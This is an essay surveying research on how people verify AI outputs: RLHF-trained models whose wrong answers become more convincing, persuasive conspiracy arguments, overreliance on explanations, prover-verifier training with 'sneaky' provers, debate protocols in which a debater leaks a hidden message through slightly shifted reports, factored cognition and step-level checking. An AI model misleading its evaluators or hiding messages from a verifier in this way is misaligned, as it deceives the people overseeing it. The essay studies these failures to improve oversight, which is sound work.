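Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this was too little to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. In the formula above, the model had almost no way to raise a, so it could gain approval only by raising m.

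They repeated the training with the general reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward model's scores again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code cut off about a third of its problem descriptions and limited its programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

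According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but a developer would normally at least let the model see the text it has to answer questions about.

The criticism concerns how the model came to write misleading answers. People who read those answers made more mistakes, so the study is still good evidence that a model's wrong answers can become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The rerun doesn't settle whether it does, because no people judged the answers, and a model that is right 72% of the time may still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. Wen and colleagues also found that when they rewarded a model for actual correctness, its remaining wrong answers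 misled people far less often.

More recent models can argue well for false claims when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. Across several frontier models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. But large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Because the researchers chose which side each model took, the experiments measure how persuasive the models can be, not whether training on approval makes them misleading.

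### Explanations in place of evidence

People can also cut a check short by choice. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, a third saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw GPT-3.5 argue for each side. The table gives the share of correct judgments, divided by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right verdict.

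| What people saw with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with an explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the paragraphs 73%, but those with an explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, people who had it did worse than people with no help at all. GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims, so people with an explanation would have done slightly better overall by copying its verdict every time.

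The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong may have been harder, since people with the paragraphs also did badly on them. The fairest comparison is therefore within the last column, where accuracy was 49% without help and 35% with a wrong explanation. Giving people both the explanation and the paragraphs did not solve the problem, although they took 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read the paragraphs. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

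A better model would raise average accuracy without making the review any sounder. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate on average with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge 84% of cases correctly but still accept about two-thirds of the model's wrong verdicts. Soundness depends on how often people accept wrong verdicts, because a dishonest prover can choose to give them.

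When people did reject a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said that a claim about a judge's death and burial was false, then gave details that supported the claim. In Wen and colleagues' study, training made wrong arguments more consistent, which would take this clue away from readers.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's answer. A clear and interesting account of the system's reasoning may not do this. They also argue that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so people working with an AI system rarely do better than both the system alone and people alone. Si and colleagues' results fit this theory. GPT-3.5's explanations summarised the evidence so that readers would not have to read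 the original paragraphs, but readers could confirm the summaries only by going back to those paragraphs.

The effort of checking may also explain why results differ between studies. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues start from the observation that some tasks and some explanations take much more mental effort than others. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to show that explanations stop people accepting wrong advice, and some researchers had turned to interfaces that force people to think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues report evidence that explanations can reduce this overreliance without such an interface.

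On this view, an explanation helps most when the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check. If the explanation is that the system compared all of Lee's sessions and found no conflict, the conference organiser can confirm this only by repeating the comparison. If the system prints Lee's two entries side by side, she can check them in seconds. There may be no similarly quick way to check a claim that a plan is safe.

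### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also do the opposite and use training to reward a model for arguments that a weaker checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error in it.

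For comparison, they first trained a model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged these later solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model had written before this training.

The main experiment used a small AI verifier and a much larger prover, and ran in rounds:

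1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. The prover wrote solutions under instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the helpful role, and wrong ones that convinced it in the sneaky role.
3. A new verifier learned from a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions, so it could learn from tricks that had fooled the previous one.

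Seventy-five people then made nearly 16,000 judgments of solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suspect developers could reduce it by having one model solve the problem freely and another rewrite the solution for readers.

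A more legible model may be the better choice even if it is less accurate, when a person reviews every answer. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time, but its reviewer misses half of its errors. She accepts 2.5 wrong answers in every 100. If a more legible model is right only 90% of the time but she misses just a fifth of its errors, she accepts two. She also rejects eight answers instead of 2.5, so she needs another way to solve those problems.

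The experiment also shows what can happen when approval is the only reward, though its verifier was an AI rather than a person. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right, training could drive the prover's accuracy below 20%. Training new verifiers on the resulting solutions generally delayed this drop.

The evidence that people can resist a sneaky prover is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged sneaky solutions, with a minute for each, and their accuracy fell as the prover went through more rounds of training. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The flaw in a sneaky solution can be small. One that convinced the verifier late in training had a single arithmetic error. Two flatmates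 need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. A reader who redid the division would catch the error, but with 45 seconds for the whole solution, she might well check something else.

The method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise developers can't tell which convincing solutions to reward. Developers would have to hope that a model trained on easier problems still wrote legibly when solving problems whose answers nobody knows.

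### Accurate reports with a hidden message

An AI system might also influence a reader without saying anything false. Suppose it has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but it is also trying to get the reader to blame poor maintenance. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only evidence that also points to poor maintenance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses this example to argue that a review can reach the right verdict and still leave the system free to pursue another aim.

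They prove a related result for an idealised debate about the output of a long computation, in which some steps depend on chance or on human judgment. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit in the computation's record is 1, and the protocol then sets the bit to 1 with that probability. The opponent can challenge any report, and the verifier settles the challenge by sampling that step many times. The reporting debater also knows a hidden fact that is irrelevant to the verdict, and shifts every report slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

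In the simplest case, an honest opponent will almost never challenge a shift smaller than 1/2,400, and such a shift changes the debater's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the shifts add up over many steps. Suppose every honest report would be 0.5 and the debater shifts each one by 0.0004. After 25 million steps, the record contains on average 20,000 more ones if the fact is true than if it is false. That difference is eight standard deviations, so anyone who knew what to look for could work out the fact from the record. More generally, the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until all of it has been disclosed.

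The theorems assume that small changes in the probabilities have a limited effect on the computation's outcome, and that both debaters can sample each step many times. The disclosure result also requires every step to have a probability between 1% and 99% and the hidden fact to be uncertain beforehand. The reports are accurate only within the protocol's tolerance. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the record contains, not whether a reader notices it or changes her mind. The theorems are motivated by the idea that selection and framing can sway people, but they don't test it.

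As a partial remedy, they also let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a constant shift does not, so longer runs expose smaller shifts but give the verifier more work. Such a test is much harder to apply to the choice of evidence about a bridge. An inspector could confirm that every photograph of rust is genuine and still not know how many photographs of sound steel the system left out.

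## Giving each checker one step of the argument

An argument that is too long for one reader may be manageable for fifty if each reads only a small part. Nobody would have to hold much in mind or stay attentive for hours, and the organiser of the review would combine their verdicts. This way of organising thought is called factored cognition. Its central hypothesis is that people can carry out complex mental tasks by splitting them, and splitting the parts again, until every part is self-contained, meaning that someone can do it without knowing what the larger task is. A person could help to solve a physics problem without knowing that it was about physics.

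The hypothesis matters for overseeing AI because people can judge short pieces of work much more easily than long ones. A developer can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. If many short pieces of work can together do the job of a long one, developers could train AI systems on small tasks that people can judge, then combine many copies of those systems to do large tasks. A group of people could also review an argument that none of them had time to read in full. But developers would have little reason to work this way if the combined system were much less capable than one trained by other means.

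*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an early trial in late 2018 in which volunteers took turns working on programming problems. Each player had ten minutes before passing the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read the notes. This player made the most progress when given a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers thought the trial was weak evidence about whether work can be divided this way in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty.

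The relay players had to find a solution. Someone checking an argument has an easier start, because the argument already comes in steps.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or false, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to rebut each step.

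Each argument had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the whole claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the expert divided the argument into subclaims. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the whole claim with all its subclaims and estimated how likely the whole claim was to be true if every subclaim were true. With this last question, Ought made checking coverage one of the steps.

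At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates. Estimates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, would give a 25th percentile of 17.5%. The step passed if that figure was above a chosen threshold, and the whole claim passed only if every step did. Ought calls this a weakest-link rule.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments of 51 arguments, two of which it left out of the depth-2 figures because some of their steps had too few judges. For each depth, it then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

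| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |

People who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones, and their median estimate was 50% for both. With depth-2 arguments, the judges together accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. This result came from a very strict setting, in which a claim passed only if hardly any judge gave any step less than 23%, so one low rating among about 30 could get it rejected.

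These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Other settings did worse. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, only 55% of the verdicts were right, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. It depends less on fine tuning to count the arguments with a step that judges found very weak, meaning that the 25th percentile of their judgments was below 25%. Nine arguments for false claims had such a step, and only one for a true claim did. So the judgments do help distinguish false claims from true ones, but the arguments for the other 16 of the 25 false claims had no such step.

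Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought examined the nine false claims that passed at a middling setting (25th percentile, threshold 50%). In eight of them, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that he was glad the political statement was spreading. He was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The rebutting expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and a quote could not show that evidence was missing.

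In another case, the judge saw quotes in which a reviewer called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were high school students. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the details that showed this were scattered through the full review, and the judge could not work it out from a few short quotes. Her estimate may have been reasonable given what she saw. Giving a checker less to read can remove the information that would have exposed the error.

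At the same setting, 12 true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of these failures. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small argument, as when a reviewer spends two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using that word.

Ought lists other reasons for caution. Its own employees wrote the arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Judges of the final step at depth 2 could see more text than judges at depth 1, but Ought still could not show that depth 2 was better. The arguments had about four steps each, which made them far shorter than those factored cognition is supposed to make manageable.

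### Combining the verdicts

When each step has a different checker, the result depends heavily on how the organiser combines the verdicts. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each checker wrongly objects to a sound step 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a single objection rejects the argument, a sound argument passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

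The organiser could avoid these false alarms by averaging the checkers' confidence, but then one checker's discovery of a fatal flaw would barely lower the score. If 19 checkers are 95% sure of their steps and the twentieth, who has found a fatal flaw, gives 5%, the average is 90.5%, which is higher than the score of a sound argument whose checkers all gave a cautious 90%. Counting objections has the same weakness, as the table shows for an argument with exactly one flaw.

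| Rule for rejecting a 20-step argument | Sound argument passes | Flawed argument passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 36% | 11% |
| At least three objections in total | 92% | 81% |
| Two of three checkers object to the same step | 86% | 19% |

The last rule is by far the best compromise, but it takes 60 judgments instead of 20. It also accepts more flawed arguments than the first rule, which rejects many of them only because a checker objected to a sound step.

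The last row assumes that the three checkers' mistakes are independent, but Ought's judges often overlooked the same missing evidence. An organiser can also reduce false alarms by having someone with more time and more of the context recheck any step that draws an objection.

### Whether people can divide the work

Sceptics of factored cognition think it fails because, as in any company, people working on parts of a problem need overlapping knowledge of the whole. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser won't suggest. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would ruin the project. On this view the relay result was predictable. Factories and markets do divide some work well,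 but a general method for overseeing AI would have to divide almost every problem, and a single part that nobody can split could block the rest.

The sceptics also worry that persuasive errors may get further than dull truths as answers pass upwards, because people at each level choose which findings to pass on. This could happen even if everyone involved is honest.

Some reply that copies of an AI system, unlike employees, would have no careers to advance at each other's expense. Developers could also work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each new person. Others reply that ten minutes was too short, and that thirty might have gone much better. The sceptics answer that small companies whose staff share a goal still struggle to coordinate, and that if a good procedure is what's missing, someone should be able to demonstrate it with people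 first.

The sceptics have the better evidence so far on solving problems, since the replies mostly concern systems and procedures that nobody had tested. The sceptics' case is weaker for checking, where the prover has to divide the argument and the organiser can reject it if the parts are unclear. But in the film reviews, the hardest step to judge was often still whether the parts together supported the conclusion.

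Ought suggested training judges better, letting rebuttals make claims of their own, and building larger trees with simpler steps, but it had not tried these changes when it reported the experiment. Larger trees could help with indirect evidence, but under a weakest-link rule each added step is another chance of a false alarm. An AI system could divide the argument instead. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method where a model rewrites a mathematical proof as separate modules and then checks each with limited context.

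### Labelling steps to train AI systems

Developers have also used judgments of single steps for training. Process supervision trains a reward model on a verdict for each step, while outcome supervision uses only whether the final result is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of difficult mathematics problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral (for example, valid but unhelpful) and usually stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

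The reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score instead, but the product worked better.

To test the reward model, Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem, picked the one with the highest score and checked its final answer. The answer was right for 78.2% of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The researchers said they did not know how far the advantage would extend beyond mathematics.

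Their labellers had a much easier job than Ought's judges. The labellers read each solution from the beginning and knew the correct final answer. In the main phase, the researchers selected convincing failures, so about 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer. The labellers therefore usually knew there was a mistake to find. Someone checking an AI system's argument for a new claim has no answer to compare it with and cannot assume that it contains a mistake.

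Picking the best of many solutions is also different from deciding whether to accept one. A reward model can rank a correct solution first and still give high scores to flawed ones, which would matter a great deal if a flawed solution were the only one available.

### How far step-level checking reaches

Later tests used harder problems, with AI models as the checkers. *Hard2Verify* contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Its human annotators counted a step as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that wrote the solutions, got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right.

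A reward model trained to judge steps scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark where most problems have a short final answer, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Weaker checkers failed mainly by marking nearly every step correct, so they caught almost no errors.

Frontier models do much better, but they still make many mistakes. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200 mathematical proofs, half of which had an error according to the benchmark. The worst model labelled every step correctly in 71.7% of the proofs, and the best in 80.3%. In one set of runs, all four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their errors had been independent, all four would probably have mislabelled no more than one or two of the same proofs. A panel of these models would therefore be much less reliable than multiplying their error rates suggests.

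But some of those 26 errors may be in the labels. The labelling was fully automated. A model wrote each sentence of a proof together with a version in Lean, a program that mechanically checks formal proofs. The first sentence whose Lean version failed was labelled wrong, along with everything after it, unless a second model decided that only the Lean version was at fault. Another model audited a sample and found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the categories with the most false alarms, but in each of the two largest categories they kept, the auditor still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

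Even so, the labels were useful for training. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the 200 proofs, compared with 60.3% after the same training on PRM800K. It also did better on *Hard2Verify*, which was labelled by people. On ProcessBench, the model trained on PRM800K did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. Skill at judging steps seems to carry over only partly between problems with short answers and proofs.

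Outside mathematics, it can be unclear what a correct step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that search for documents before answering a question. In its audit, the AI labeller and a frontier model agreed closely on whether answers were good (κ = 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed little more than expected by chance on whether a passage of reasoning added useful new information (κ = 0.12), though such passages made up only a tenth of the audit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a similar problem with AI agents. Developers often have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome, so the label depends on everything that happened afterwards rather than on a check of that action alone.

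### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Checkers can also divide the work by field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out a heart condition. Their method uses these judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

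Suppose each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, the organiser records whether the AI system avoided the excluded answer. A system that is right always avoids it. A system that is wrong still avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If q is the share of such questions on which the system avoided the excluded answer, its estimated accuracy is:

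A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the organiser needs more of them, by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, about 386 exclusions give as precise an estimate as 100 full answers. For a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options, the same precision takes 7,100 exclusions.

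Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical abstracts and Japanese financial reports. They generated the exclusions from the known answers instead of recruiting specialists. On the medical abstracts, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% using only exclusions and 70.4% using full answers. These tests support the statistical method, but they do not measure how often a cardiologist would wrongly exclude a heart condition.

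The estimate describes the system's average accuracy and is little guide to whether any one answer is right. With four options, a wrong answer survives one specialist's exclusion two times out of three. To establish an answer by elimination, the organiser would need to reliably exclude every other option and be certain that the list contained the right one. Yin and colleagues accept that open-ended problems may not fit the multiple-choice form, but suggest that some can be made to fit. When an online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. But they may all correctly say no if the fault lies in how two components work together.

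## Spending a limited effort budget on a whole review

Several specialists can share a review, but a person working alone has only her own time and attention, so she must decide how many checks to make and how much effort to give each. A longer review is not always better. Zhang and colleagues' model calculates which review lengths keep both kinds of error within chosen limits, given how well a person carries out a single check.

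### From one check to a verdict

Suppose the claim is false. A check catches it if the check would fail when done correctly and the organiser does it correctly. Let q be an upper limit on the false-pass probability and c a lower limit on her execution reliability. The check then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so the false claim passes with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

For Freivalds' test of a matrix product, q = 1/2. If she carries it out correctly at least 90% of the time, p = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The formula assumes that a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake in the test. Some mistakes would lead her to reject the claim by luck, so its real chance of passing may be lower.

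The organiser starts with a score of 1 and divides it by p after each passed check. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is her limit on false acceptances. With δ = 0.05, she needs a score of 20. At p = 0.55, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82, so five passes bring it to 19.9 and she needs a sixth. If she never made mistakes, p would be 0.5 and five passes would be enough.

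She can also ask questions that do not count as evidence, such as asking for an explanation of an entry. These questions do not change the score, but they use up some of her rounds.

### Why adapting does not help the prover

The score works like money that the organiser bets, all of it each time, on the next check passing. If the check passes, she receives her stake divided by p, and if it fails, she loses everything. A false claim passes with probability at most p, so on average she has at most p × (score/p) afterwards, which is the amount she bet.

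She began with 1, so her average score at the end of reviews of false claims is at most 1. If she reached 20 in more than 5% of those reviews, the average would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. She therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the general result to the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that it doesn't matter when she decides, because nobody can make a fair game favourable by choosing when to quit.

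The prover may use everything it has seen to shape its next answer. This doesn't help it as long as q and c remain valid limits after every history and for every answer it could give. The organiser must also set q and c before each check and keep the threshold fixed.

The probability that a claim is true still depends on how many false claims people submit, so a score of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the AI system revises a rejected schedule, a new review begins with a new 5% risk. If the system submitted twenty false schedules in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was accepted. Someone who questions a chatbot's answers and keeps telling it to try again until one passes is taking this risk.

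### What each check costs a true claim

A true claim has to survive every round. It survives a round if the system gives an adequate answer, which an honest prover does with probability at least a, and the organiser checks that answer correctly, which she does with probability at least c. If these bounds hold in each of n rounds, and n passes are enough to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. With a = 0.99 and c = 0.98, this lower bound is about 74% for ten rounds.

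Unlike the limit on false acceptances, the limit on false rejections depends on an assumption about the prover's honesty. *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (2026) starts from a similar imbalance in statistical tests based on betting, where the betting rule alone limits false alarms but limiting missed discoveries requires something more.

Zhang and Sedoc (2025) presented an earlier version of the model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*. According to *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), both error rates in that version shrink exponentially as the dialogue goes on. In the newer model, longer reviews reduce the chance of accepting a false claim but increase the chance of rejecting a true one.

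Both limits are pessimistic. A reviewer would reach the first only if her botched checks always passed false claims, and the second only if they always failed true ones. Someone who accepts whatever she can't follow will rarely reject a true claim, and someone who rejects whatever she can't follow will rarely accept a false one, so neither would reach both limits.

### The shortest and the longest review

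Zhang and colleagues work through an example with q = 0.20. The verifier wants to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time. The prover always answers adequately. The verifier's execution reliability is 98.5% on the first check and drops by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. She has time for 14 checks.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim rejected, at most |
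|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | under 0.00001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | under 0.00001% | 22.0% |

The limits guarantee that a review of 2 to 11 checks meets both targets, because one check is too few for the first target and twelve are too many for the second. A verifier who follows the scoring rule accepts after two passes. She would continue to 11 only if she had decided beforehand to make that many checks. She would gain almost nothing after the first few, while each check adds about two percentage points to the risk of rejecting a true claim.

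The range narrows quickly as people become less reliable. If c were 0.90 on every check, only a review of two checks would qualify. At c = 0.85, no review would qualify, because the first target requires at least three checks and the second allows only one. A review outside the range may still meet both targets, but the verifier has no guarantee of this.

Most people would look again after a failed check instead of rejecting the claim immediately. Suppose that c is 0.85 and the verifier repeats each failed check once, rejecting the claim only if it fails twice. If her mistakes on the two attempts are independent, a true claim fails both at most 0.15² = 2.25% of the time. Each check now catches a false claim at least 0.8 × 0.85² = 58% of the time, down from 68%. Three checks, with repeats where needed, then accept a false claim at most 7.5% of the time and reject a true one at most 6.6% of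 the time, so she can meet both targets again. Repeating a check helps with slips such as misreading a time, but someone who has misunderstood a definition will probably make the same mistake on the second attempt.

### Where effort, load, expertise and fatigue come in

So far c has been a given number. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it depends on the effort e that a person spends on a check, the cognitive load ℓ of the check, and her expertise and tools, which they combine in one number ξ:

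c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

The first factor, f, rises with effort and expertise but never exceeds 1. The second falls as the load grows, but more slowly for an expert, because r also rises with expertise.

If the verifier has a total effort budget E and divides it equally among n checks, each gets E/n. Adding a check then makes a true claim more likely to fail, because the claim faces one more check and every check gets less effort. In an example with the same q and targets as before, a budget of 20 units gives a c of about 96.5% for each of two checks but only about 95% for each of four. This budget allows at most four checks, while 180 units allow up to ten. The minimum is two checks at every budget from 20 to 180 units, because two are enough to meet the first target. More effort per check therefore helps mainly by protecting true claims.

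The model represents fatigue as a cap on the number of rounds. A rejection at the cap means only that the verifier ran out of rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an interface could tell the user this. A cap fits the code reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment fairly well, since they mainly stopped sooner in their second long review. It doesn't describe people whose attention declines as they continue, but the model can account for them by lowering c each round.

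The formula is only an illustration, as Zhang and colleagues say, and the version behind their numbers gives odd results at the extremes. For example, someone with no expertise who puts no effort into the first check still has a 90% chance of doing it correctly. Accuracy might depend much more steeply on effort than the formula assumes, in which case splitting a small budget among several checks would reduce accuracy far more than the example suggests.

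### Five easy checks against one hard one

The model also compares a series of local checks with a one-shot check of the whole claim. An exact one-shot check has q = 0, so a false claim can pass only if the person makes a mistake. The limit on false acceptances is then 1 − c, and a more exact method cannot lower it. The limits for local checks multiply, so several weak checks together can have a lower limit than one strong check.

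In the example, a verifier checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices modulo 101. She wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a correct one at most 10% of the time. She has 120 units of effort and a tool that does exact arithmetic. She can spend all 120 units on multiplying the matrices herself, or run Freivalds' test five times, spending 24 units on each run. Zhang and colleagues assume a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each run of the test. They also assume that the system answers adequately at least 99% of the time when the verifier questions it during the test.

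| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication, load 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five runs of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Full multiplication, load 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Five is the only number of runs that works. With four, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.5%. With six, each run gets only 20 units of effort, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to about 87%. Doing the full multiplication twice would not work either. It would limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 0.4%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct one would fall to 88%, and the arithmetic would exceed a cap that applies to both kinds of review.

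In the last row, halving the assumed load makes the single exact check meet both targets, and it then accepts more correct products than the five local checks. The result therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. The full multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations, less than seven times the 2,340 in one run of the test, but its assumed load is 14 to 20 times as high. If load grew in proportion to the arithmetic, the full multiplication would have a load of about 0.08 and would easily meet both targets. Cognitive load may not grow in that proportion, so it needs to be measured.

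The example also favours local checks because its budget is large. In the formula for effort, f stops rising at 0.995, and both 24 and 120 units are enough to reach that ceiling. Dividing the budget by five therefore doesn't make each check less reliable here, but it would with a smaller budget.

The comparison is about splitting the work, not about conversing with the system. A verifier can run Freivalds' test on a finished matrix product without asking the system anything. The model does not show whether a dialogue is better than a well-organised document with the same evidence.

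### A schedule that no budget can rescue

The conference schedule needs many more checks, because a conflict may violate only one of its 100 requirements. If the organiser always picks requirements at random and carries out each check correctly with probability at least 0.9, a schedule with a conflict passes a check with probability at most 1 − 0.9/100 = 0.991. She then needs 332 passed checks to limit false acceptances to 5%, compared with 299 if she never made mistakes. If she picks at random only one time in five and otherwise follows her own suspicions, she needs 1,663.

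Zhang and colleagues give her a budget of 20 rounds. Even if she draws at random every time and all 20 checks pass, her score rises only from 1 to about 1.2. She needs a score of 20 to accept a schedule, so she will reject every schedule, including the good ones.

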